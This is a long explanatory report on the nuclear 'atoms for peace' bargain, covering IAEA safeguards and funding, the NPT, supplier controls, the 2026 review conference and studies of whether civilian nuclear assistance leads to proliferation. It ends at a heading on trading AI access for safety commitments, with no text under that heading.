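President Dwight Eisenhower made the original offer in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered to the UN General Assembly that December. He argued that secrecy could not last, because the knowledge several countries already had would "eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". He proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments hand over some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store it securely and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity in "power-starved areas".

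Eisenhower also meant the plan to help with arms control. Material given to the agency would no longer be available for bombs, and working on the plan together would give the rival powers something new to discuss. He saw a "great virtue" in a plan that could start without the "mutual suspicions" that any attempt at worldwide inspection would arouse. He was therefore using access to get around a stalled safety negotiation.

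Governments restored inspections when they wrote the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened for signature in October 1956. Under the Statute, a country that wants help with a reactor describes its project to the Board of Governors. If the Board approves, the country promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to verify that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors can go "at all times to all places" relevant to the project. If the country breaks the terms and does not correct the violation in time, the agency can stop its help and take back what it supplied, and the Board reports the violation to the UN Security Council.

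This was a simple form of issue linkage, but it had a large gap. Safeguards applied only to projects that the agency supported and to whatever else a government asked it to inspect. A country could accept inspectors at one reactor and build another by itself without telling anyone. Suppliers also preferred to deal directly with their customers, so Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material never became important, and the agency had less to withhold than he had imagined.

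### What each side promised in the NPT

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 closed most of this gap for the countries that joined. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Most of the bargain is in four articles, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) reproduces on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

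- Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them.
- Under Article III, the same countries accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, including anything they produce themselves. No member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided that a country keeps its promises about weapons. Members also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
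- Under Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

| | What they give | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with nuclear weapons | A promise not to pass weapons on; help with civilian technology; negotiations on disarmament | Fewer nuclear rivals; no duty to accept inspections or to disarm by a given date |
| Countries without them | A pledge not to acquire weapons; inspection of all their nuclear material | A recognised right to civilian technology and help with it; neighbours under inspection; a promise of disarmament talks |

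The treaty's promises differ greatly in precision. A country without nuclear weapons had to start negotiating its safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the time it joined if that was later. The agreement had to be in force within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Articles IV and VI contain no deadlines or amounts. The "fullest possible" exchange in Article IV could mean whatever a customer can use or whatever a supplier considers safe, and most later disputes over access have been about this difference.

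IAEA assistance was also a weak incentive to join the NPT, because countries could receive it without joining. Pakistan never joined the treaty but belongs to the IAEA and receives its assistance. Many suppliers, however, later refused to sell reactors to countries that had not placed all their nuclear material under safeguards.

### Two tasks and two sources of money

The IAEA must "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve military purposes. It promotes the technology mostly through training and advice, which it calls technical cooperation. The IAEA (2004) reported 3,121 expert and lecturer assignments and 2,107 training course places in 2003. According to a working paper by the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western governments, 146 IAEA members have taken part in technical cooperation, including 35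 of the least developed countries.

The Statute funds the two tasks separately. Safeguards count as an administrative expense, so all members must help pay for them through their dues. Assistance projects depend on voluntary contributions to a separate fund, though dues cover the cost of managing them. The Belfer Center's *What Price Nuclear Governance*, a Harvard report on the IAEA's finances, describes the balance between safeguards and assistance as the agency's most contentious budget issue.

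After the NPT came into force, inspectors had many more places to visit, and by the early 1980s safeguards took almost half of the regular budget. Developing countries argued that the agency's founders had given the promotion of peaceful use at least as much priority as safeguards. They wanted the regular budget to cover assistance, or at least a matching increase in the voluntary fund whenever safeguards received more money.

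The main donors argued that countries normally give aid by choice. They also feared that if aid and inspections shared a single budget, developing countries could block money for inspections until they got more aid. The fear was realistic, because a budget needs a two-thirds majority on the Board.

In 1981 the agency's General Conference, where developing countries have most of the votes, asked for assistance to be funded from the regular budget or an equally reliable source. The donors ignored the request to use the regular budget, but the Board agreed that year to set three-year funding targets and calculate each member's share. The Belfer Center calls this the "paradoxical idea" of "assessed voluntary contributions". Lawrence Scheinman, a safeguards expert whom the Belfer Center cites, considered the arrangement remarkably successful at producing steady and rising funds.

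Developing countries also won a discount, which the agency calls shielding, on their share of safeguards costs. In 2014, 116 members received it. Richer members made up the difference, so the discount did not reduce the money for inspections. By then, some of the countries receiving it hardly needed help. China saved almost €1.8 million in 2015, more than any other country. The Board plans to end the discount by 2030.

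### The 2003 package

In 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was seeking the agency's first large budget increase in more than 15 years. Shortly before the deadline, he told the Board that members had reached no consensus and that further delay would take the agency into "uncharted territory", according to a published IAEA statement. The two diplomats leading the negotiations concluded that an agreement everyone could accept would have to cover other issues as well as the budget. They drew up what the IAEA's record of the talks calls a "Package Proposal".

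The Board accepted the package in July. The IAEA announced an increase of $15 million over that year's regular budget of $245 million, with the increase growing to $25 million by 2007. In his *Statement to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei said most of the new money would go to verification, but called the budget balanced between the agency's "regulatory and developmental" work.

The assistance fund also grew, but later and by less than the regular budget. Its target was $74.75 million in both 2003 and 2004, then rose to $77.5 million for 2005 and $80 million for 2007. This was a total increase of 7 percent, compared with about 10 percent agreed for the regular budget. The difference looks much larger in the agency's annual reports, which give regular budgets of $249 million for 2003 and, in the IAEA's *Annual Report 2004* (2005), $304 million for 2004. A weaker dollar probably caused most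 of that jump, since the agency spends mainly in euros and had agreed to an increase of only $15 million.

The package shows that inspections and assistance can grow together, and that negotiators believed they needed a broad deal to pass a budget meant mainly for inspections. The budget might have passed without that deal, because the American government strongly supported the increase and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea gave other governments good reason to support it in 2003.

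### Did assistance crowd out inspections?

The IAEA paid for assistance and inspections from separate funds, which largely kept them from competing for the same money. Spending on assistance equaled 69.5 percent of the safeguards budget in 2006 and 50 percent in 2012, but the Belfer Center attributes such swings to changes in the verification budget, not to cuts in assistance.

The countries that cared most about inspections also put the tightest limit on them, by holding down the IAEA's budget. Since the mid-1980s, the Geneva Group, made up of the largest contributors to the UN system, has usually insisted that the budget grow no faster than inflation. In 2007 ElBaradei asked for 22 percent more for the next two years and warned that the safeguards work was being "eroded over time". The Board approved only an average price adjustment of 2.8 percent for 2008. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*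 (Mayhew and Kirsten, 2023) found that the budget was still not keeping up with what members asked the agency to do.

Governments that wanted more inspections often paid for them separately. In 2013 the United States gave about €22 million to safeguards on top of its compulsory €36 million, together about a third of all safeguards funding. Inspections, like assistance projects, therefore rely on voluntary money. The agency collected 92.8 percent of its compulsory dues in 2013 and 89.5 percent of its target for the assistance fund in 2014, so compulsory funding was only slightly more reliable.

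This difference may since have disappeared. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 commentary by two former officials, reports that the United States and China have increasingly failed to pay on time. Together they owe 45 percent of the annual budget, or roughly $250 million. In June the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without large payments soon. Developing countries' demands for assistance did not cause the shortfall.

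The argument over balance has still taken up time and damaged goodwill. After a bitter budget dispute in 2013, the Board set up a working group that held 15 plenary meetings over nine months. It recommended little beyond asking members to contribute more to the assistance fund, and on time. Donors might also hesitate to propose more money for safeguards if they expect to pay for assistance as well, though the amounts in 2003 were too small for this to matter much.

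In a leaked 2010 American cable quoted by the Belfer Center, a French diplomat called assistance "the price we pay" for developing countries' acquiescence to safeguards. The British ambassador reportedly added that London "doesn't give two hoots" about the assistance programme because it costs so little. Britain contributed about £2.7 million in 2014, or 0.02 percent of its foreign aid.

But a donor that gives assistance mainly to avoid disputes with recipients has little reason to check whether the assistance works. Donors complain about thin project proposals, and developing countries have resisted major reform. In 2014 the working group gave only lukewarm support to measuring what projects achieved instead of counting completed activities. The Belfer Center suspects "an unspoken compact on all sides" to leave the programme alone. If so, linking assistance to nonproliferation protected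 the assistance budget but may have made the assistance less useful.

### Supplier controls after India's test

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT and described the test as a "peaceful" explosion. Supplier countries took the test as proof that civilian help could bring a country close to having a weapon. In 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries began meeting in London, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

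The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on a shared list of exports. They also asked suppliers to be cautious about selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, since both processes can produce the material for a bomb. This restraint applied even to buyers that had joined the NPT and opened all their facilities to inspectors. The same year, the US Congress passed a law setting stricter conditions for American exports, which meant reopening agreements that other governments had already signed.

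Many developing countries regarded the new controls as a breach of the bargain. They had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for technology, and a small group of exporters, meeting in private, was now demanding more. They based their legal case on Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and promises exchange of technology. They also resented facing restrictions because of the conduct of India, which had never signed the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries at the IAEA, has continued to call such restrictions incompatible with the NPT.

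The suppliers could answer from the same treaty. Article I forbids the five nuclear powers to help another country "in any way" to make a bomb, and the Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy depends on the treaty's promises about weapons. An enrichment plant brings a country much closer to a weapon than a hospital's radiation machine does, and inspectors might notice a diversion of nuclear material too late to stop it. On this reading, suppliers could refuse to sell one dangerous technology and still meet a general duty to cooperate.

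Each side could defend its interpretation, because the negotiators in 1968 had not specified which technologies the exchange covered. The suppliers weakened their case in 2008, when they exempted India from the rule that customers must place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India gained access to civilian nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. Countries that had given up the option of a bomb could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so.

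### The Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while letting the IAEA inspect the facilities it had declared. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked whether declared material was still where it should be. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help inspectors find activities a government had hidden. A country that adopts it provides much more information, including about research and imports, and lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples.

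Governments can choose whether to accept the protocol. Most NPT members have accepted it, but some, including Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, have not. Iran applied it for a time without ratifying it. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, wants NPT members to call for universal adoption.

Resistance to the Additional Protocol grew partly because suppliers tied it to access to nuclear technology. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed allowing only countries that had signed it to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. The Non-Aligned Movement replied that a voluntary agreement must not become a condition for trade or assistance that the NPT had already promised. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. To accommodate Argentina and Brazil, it accepted a regional inspection arrangement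 as a temporary substitute.

Some states had reasons besides access to nuclear technology for refusing stricter safeguards. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled them out until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil also wanted to keep inspectors from learning the design of its centrifuges. Egypt objected to accepting further obligations while Israel stayed outside the NPT. Better access alone might not have persuaded either government.

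There is some evidence that access to nuclear assistance can encourage countries to accept stricter inspections, or at least reward them for doing so. Using IAEA data, Getmansky found in *Who Gets What from IOs* that accepting tougher inspections made a country more likely to receive assistance, but only if it did not share American policy preferences. One would expect this pattern if donors were using assistance to win over governments that had few other reasons to cooperate. But it does not prove that those governments accepted inspections to get assistance, because they might have become more cooperative for other reasons and then found it easier to get help.

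It was probably harder to persuade states to accept the protocol because the NPT had already recognised a permanent right to civilian technology in return for the inspections that existed in 1968. When those inspections proved too weak, suppliers had to offer something new or threaten to withhold technology that their customers believed they had already earned.

### Two conventions in five months

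Countries agreed much faster on what to do about accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents.

Under the Convention on Early Notification, a government must promptly notify other countries if an accident may spread significant radiation to them. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident and provide data that help them predict where the radiation will go. The Convention on Assistance lets a country ask other members or the IAEA for help in an emergency. A country that is asked must promptly decide whether it can help, but it does not have to agree. The notification convention came into force in October 1986 and the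 assistance convention in February 1987.

Several things made this possible. Chernobyl had shown that wind could carry radioactive material to countries that had nothing to do with the reactor, and the Soviet government, embarrassed by its silence, supported an agreement. Giving a warning also requires little of a state and reveals much less than an inspection does. IAEA experts had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so negotiators had texts to build on.

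Almost every government wanted warnings for its own sake, so nobody had to offer reactors or fuel in return. The access half of the bargain may still have helped indirectly, by giving both Cold War blocs and many developing countries a reason to belong to the agency where they negotiated. But the accident was the main reason they acted, and its effect was limited. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants, which is enforced mainly through criticism from other members.

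### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty. By custom they adopt a final document only by consensus, which they have often failed to reach. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a history of the meetings by the Indian think tank MP-IDSA, reports that in 1990 members discussed peaceful uses and safeguards at length but could not agree on disarmament and a nuclear test ban. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. Because it would no longer expire, countries without nuclear weapons had less leverage over those that had them.

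The 2026 NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May without agreement, the third failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, had prepared four drafts over four weeks but did not put the last one to a decision. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the final obstacle was a paragraph on Iran, which included a statement that it "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional issue. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* names the United States as the main country that blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia in 2022.

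The dispute over Iran involves both halves of the bargain. American officials accused Iran of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose and of denying inspectors access. Iranian officials have long defended enrichment as a right under Article IV, and at the conference they condemned the American and Israeli attacks on their country. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had already forced IAEA inspectors to leave, although they still visit the Russian-supplied power plant at Bushehr.

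Assistance for developing countries did not cause the 2026 NPT Review Conference to fail. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports general support for the treaty and for peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York* describes disarmament as the most fragile part of the treaty and says nonproliferation and peaceful use still work relatively well. The conference's last draft left out much of the earlier, stronger language on disarmament, including criticism of countries that are expanding their arsenals.

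*A Broken Bargain*, an analysis by the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat disarmament, safeguards and peaceful use as separate obligations, when each was originally a reason to accept the others. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made a similar point after the conference, telling the nuclear powers it was wrong to assume that other states would keep their nonproliferation promises if the nuclear powers did not disarm. All of these obligations remain legally binding without a final document, but in November 2026 *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over all three.

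On the last day, the United States proposed that members adopt only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Japan agreed, but Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The Chinese delegate objected to picking out one part of a package. Members therefore left without even a procedural reform and will not hold another review conference until 2031.

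## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology help or hurt nonproliferation?

Critics have long suspected that sharing civilian nuclear technology helps countries build weapons. In 1946, seven years before Eisenhower proposed such sharing, a US government report concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful nuclear industry needed the same technology. Since 2009, political scientists have tested the suspicion by comparing which countries received nuclear help with which ones tried to build a bomb. Help in making bomb material has the clearest link to those attempts. Power reactors by themselves seem to have added little risk, and researchers disagree about most other kinds of help.

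### Three studies of nuclear assistance

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. A government that already has nuclear engineers and equipment can build a weapon more cheaply, so it is more likely to try in a crisis.

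However, countries that sign nuclear agreements do not always receive the technology. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The number of agreements may therefore partly measure a government's interest in nuclear technology rather than how much it received.

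In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted only "sensitive" assistance, which meant helping a country design weapons, supplying it with significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helping it build plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). Twelve countries received such help between 1945 and 2000. After allowing for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, Kroenig found that recipients were about eight times as likely as other countries to acquire nuclear weapons at any given time. The estimate was higher when Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries. Industrial capacity had a larger effect, raising the risk about thirtyfold.

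The estimate for sensitive assistance depends on very few countries. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance first. Without any two of these three, the result is no longer statistically significant. But Kroenig also shows in detail how the help mattered. Israel went from a small research programme to a bomb within a decade with help from France, which built it a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests.

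These three cases are not a fair test of the peaceful-use bargain, because much of the help was hardly peaceful. Israel and Pakistan received weapon designs, and the Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against a possible American attack. Other countries on Kroenig's list, such as Japan and Brazil, received help with reprocessing or enrichment but did not build weapons.

Kroenig also checked whether foreign help with building a research or power reactor had the same effect as sensitive assistance. Countries that received reactor help were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. Kroenig suggested that the NPT's bargain might explain this.

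This result conflicts with Fuhrmann's conclusion that even ordinary civilian help is dangerous. Kroenig and three other critics responded to Fuhrmann in a published exchange, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's 2009 studies differ partly in what they measure. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor, so a country with one small research reactor counted the same as one with a large nuclear industry. The agreements Fuhrmann studied cover many more kinds of help, including training.

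Countries can get nuclear technology from the IAEA as well as from other governments, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow extended the question to the agency's technical assistance (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014). In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), they found a higher risk of proliferation among countries that received its help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. The IAEA also helps with other things, such as medicine and agriculture, so this is a reason to worry about one part of its programme rather than all of it. But countries can choose which projects to request, and a government that already wanted weapons would have had good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

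### How selection can mislead

All these studies face selection effects because countries do not receive help or join treaties at random. A government that wants weapons has an extra reason to seek civilian technology, while one that never wanted them gives up little by joining the NPT. Either pattern can produce a strong correlation even if the help or the treaty has no effect.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and 40 percent of them start a weapons programme regardless of what other countries do. The other 80 never start one. Countries that want weapons are more likely to seek civilian help and less likely to join the treaty.

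| Group | Countries | Countries that want weapons | Weapons programmes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive civilian help | 50 | 15 | 6 | 12% |
| Receive no help | 50 | 5 | 2 | 4% |
| Join the treaty | 80 | 10 | 4 | 5% |
| Stay outside it | 20 | 10 | 4 | 20% |

Neither civilian help nor the treaty had any effect in this example, even though help appears to triple the risk of a weapons programme and the treaty appears to cut it by three quarters. A researcher who knew which 20 countries wanted weapons could compare only those countries and would find the same rate of 40 percent in every group. Real researchers cannot observe what governments secretly want, so they use factors that probably affect it, such as whether a country has a long-standing rival or a nuclear-armed ally.

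Selection can also make assistance look safer than it is. If suppliers in the example had turned away 10 of the 15 countries that wanted weapons and helped 10 uninterested ones instead, the rates would be 4 percent with assistance and 12 percent without it, and assistance would seem to prevent proliferation.

Suppliers choose their customers more for political and economic gain than to avoid risky ones. In the later book *Atomic Assistance*, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann argues that they use nuclear help to strengthen relations with allies, limit their adversaries' influence and get better access to oil. A country with a dangerous neighbour may be a valuable ally and also want a bomb, which makes Fuhrmann's finding about threatened countries harder to interpret. Threats may lead countries to misuse the technology they receive, but they may also explain why those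 countries both received help and wanted weapons.

### The record of power reactors

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. The main data cover each country in each year from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000.

The answer depends on what counts as a nuclear power programme. Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes in 0.17 percent of the years observed, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the figures are 0.51 percent for countries with a programme and 0.20 percent for those without. But these percentages are based on only about 15 weapons programmes. Counting reactors under construction raises the number of weapons programmes started by countries with nuclear power programmes from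 one to four, which reverses the comparison.

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes it easier for them to build weapons. After adjusting for this, Miller estimated on the broader measure that a nuclear power programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. In seven of Miller's nine versions of the analysis, power programmes were associated with a lower risk.

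Miller left NPT membership and cooperation agreements out of the main analysis because they might result from a country's power programme, in which case adjusting for them could hide part of the programme's effect. The conclusion held when Miller added NPT membership as a check.

The order of events also casts doubt on the idea that reactors commonly lead to weapons programmes. By 2009, 28 countries had built, inherited or started building power reactors without ever pursuing a bomb. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors only after starting a weapons programme. Argentina is the only country that had a working power reactor before its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to acquire a bomb.

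Power programmes also did not clearly help countries that pursued weapons to acquire them. Of the nine countries that pursued weapons and had a power programme by the end, four acquired them: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the eight without one, three did: China, Israel and North Korea. If North Korea counts as having a power programme, the success rates are 50 percent with one and 29 percent without. With so few cases, even that gap could easily be due to chance, and it shrinks or reverses when Miller uses other researchers' lists of weapons programmes.

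Miller's argument also rests on few cases, so a modest effect could go undetected. Miller considers whether the United States might have stopped the most dangerous countries from building reactors, which would make reactors look safer than they are. The United States tried this with Libya and Iran but succeeded only with Libya, and both countries already had weapons programmes. Countries that build reactors may also be less interested in weapons for unmeasured reasons. Miller found little evidence for this but could not rule it out.

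### Capability, inspection and leverage

Miller's results can be reconciled with Fuhrmann's because civilian nuclear technology can affect proliferation in several ways at once:

- **Capability.** Engineers, equipment and nuclear material make a weapon easier to build.
- **Inspection.** Imported facilities usually come with safeguards, and they give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch. Secret weapons work is then more likely to come to light.
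- **Leverage.** A country that depends on foreign fuel and parts has more to lose if its suppliers cut it off.

A correlation between civilian nuclear help and weapons shows only the net result. A near-zero correlation could mean that help has no effect, or that inspections and leverage offset a large increase in capability. Miller favours the second explanation and tested parts of it.

Miller studied detection using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 52 percent of assessments when the country had no nuclear power programme, but in only 15 percent when it had one. Their assessments were accurate about a third of the time in both groups, since analysts more often exaggerated a country's progress towards a bomb when it had a power programme.

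Analysts therefore seem to have watched these countries more closely, though the documents governments choose to declassify may not be typical. The comparison also doesn't show how much analysts learned from IAEA inspectors and how much from spying. Miller found that this attention had consequences. Among countries pursuing weapons, those with power programmes faced American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for the others.

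Iraq shows why withholding reactors would not have been enough. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable Iraqi weapons programme, and judged that Iraq's chances of having a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on obtaining a foreign reactor. But after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had turned to enriching uranium, which does not require a reactor, and it kept most of this work secret. A country that forgoes the help available through civilian nuclear trade also avoids much of the scrutiny that comes with it.

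The leverage effect is strongest for countries with light water reactors, the most common type, because few countries make the fuel for them. When Miller wrote, only 12 countries produced fuel rods for these reactors, while 31 had working nuclear power programmes. As early as 1957, a National Security Council report argued that American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

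Different kinds of help affect capability and leverage differently. An enrichment plant raises a country's capability and reduces suppliers' leverage, because the country no longer relies on imported fuel. Training raises capability less, but suppliers can't take the knowledge back. A reactor that runs on imported fuel gives suppliers leverage for as long as it operates, because they can withhold the fuel. Miller uses this last point to explain why power programmes seem safer than the cooperation agreements and IAEA assistance in the earlier studies. Losing a power programme harms a country far more than losing a cooperation agreement or a technical assistance project.

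### South Korea, Taiwan and India

South Korea and Taiwan show how supplying civilian nuclear technology can give the supplier leverage over the recipient. Both launched weapons programmes and then, in the 1970s, began building nuclear power plants with foreign help. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and wanted nuclear power to reduce this dependence. But its reactors would run on fuel from the United States. In 1977, the American government demanded limits on Taiwan's nuclear work. Most of the Taiwanese officials who met to discuss the demand said they had to agree, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity.

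South Korea faced similar pressure. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to stop South Korea from getting power reactors unless it dropped its plan for a reprocessing plant. The 1973 oil crisis had made nuclear power especially important to the South Korean economy. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

Taiwan is also on Kroenig's list of countries that received sensitive assistance, because France had helped it with reprocessing. Washington could still stop Taiwan because it depended on American supplies. Taiwan later promised not to make nuclear fuel in a civilian cooperation agreement with the United States, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*. The United Arab Emirates had been the first country to make this commitment, in 2009.

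In both cases, the United States also threatened to end its military protection and foreign aid, and these threats might have been enough without the threat to cut off nuclear supplies. Miller acknowledges that friends of the United States are easy cases for the argument, since they are the most likely to give in.

Sweden's experience also supports the argument. Sweden designed its nuclear power programme so that it could also produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, Swedish officials had concluded that light water reactors, which would run on enriched uranium from the United States and be subject to American inspections, would be cheaper. The price was low partly because the American government wanted to encourage countries to choose reactors that were less useful for making weapons. Sweden had other reasons to abandon its weapons project, but its growing dependence on American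 technology made the project much harder.

India used civilian nuclear help to develop a weapons capability, as critics of the bargain fear. It took the plutonium for its 1974 test from its Canadian reactor, and it used its power programme to justify building plants that could produce material for weapons. India is the clearest example of the capability effect, and the other two effects did not offset it. American intelligence generally judged India's progress correctly or overestimated it, so detection was not the main problem. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s but then waived them because it had other priorities in the region.

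The rules were also weaker when India was building its programme. A stricter American export law, passed only in 1978, required safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the customer had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

Pakistan likewise used its power programme to justify plants that could make material for weapons, and the United States waived sanctions on it too. Miller concludes from such cases that keeping civilian technology from leading to weapons depends heavily on suppliers threatening or imposing costly sanctions. Inspectors and spies can reveal a weapons programme, but someone must then be willing to act on what they find.

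### Did the treaty itself restrain its members?

Researchers have had even more trouble measuring the effect of the NPT. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied the findings of 13 earlier quantitative studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces their tally. Its title raises the possibility that the effect is "a fundamentally unidentified question", meaning one that the available data cannot answer.

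Almost every country has joined the NPT, and the few that never did include India, Israel and Pakistan, which all built weapons. The treaty may have held its members back, or governments determined to have a bomb may have refused to sign. Kroenig found that members were less likely to acquire weapons even after adjusting for their wealth, industry and security, but these adjustments only partly capture how much a government wants a bomb.

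Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this selection and still found that treaty members were less likely to pursue weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* draws on their study to give two reasons the treaty might work. Members learn more about each other's nuclear activities, which makes cheating riskier. Domestic politics can also help keep a government to its promise.

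The second CSIS article adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. That record is impressive, but it makes the treaty sound more effective than it was. North Korea joined in 1985 and did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. By then, according to the agency's analysis, it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It later left the treaty and tested a weapon in 2006.

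Kaplow and Brown found a proliferation risk in IAEA fuel-cycle assistance. Kaplow's later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), calls the nonproliferation regime a "surprising success" in its subtitle. The two positions are compatible, because inspections, pledges and supplier pressure could hold back most countries even if one part of the assistance programme made weapons easier for a few to build.

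The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of access. Suppliers often demanded safeguards from customers outside the NPT, and some countries may have joined partly to get technology. If so, a study that adjusts for access when estimating the effect of membership might leave out one of the main ways the treaty works.

### Which kinds of access carried the risk?

The studies and cases together suggest a rough ranking of the kinds of access by how dangerous they were.

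| Kind of access | Effect on ability to build a bomb | Leverage for suppliers | Evidence that it led to weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon designs, enrichment and reprocessing | Large | Little once the plants work | Strong, but from a few countries |
| Training and fuel-cycle advice | Moderate and lasting | Little | Some, though selection may explain it |
| Power reactors using imported fuel | Limited without a reprocessing plant | Large if suppliers act together | Little |

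However, counting only actual weapons may understate the risk. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had power programmes. Some of these countries could build a bomb fairly quickly. According to the book chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a country can gain political benefits from such a programme without assembling a weapon, although the strategy has serious risks. Miller considers this outcome imperfect but much better than the spread of actual weapons, since a country without them cannot start a nuclear war.

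A supplier's leverage also depends on customers having few other suppliers to choose from. In 2017, American companies had export contracts for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Miller was cautiously hopeful that other suppliers would enforce similar rules, because all the main ones belong to the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States could also use financial sanctions, which helped produce the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. But Miller advised against demanding that every customer promise not to make its own fuel, because some would buy from Russia instead, and the United States would lose influence over them.

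Civilian access was therefore most dangerous when it gave a country that felt threatened the means to make material for a bomb, and when suppliers were unwilling to cut off a customer that broke the rules. It was safest when a country could not fuel its reactors by itself, accepted inspections at all its facilities, and believed that its suppliers would stop the fuel if it tried to build a weapon.

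## Could access to AI be traded for safety commitments?

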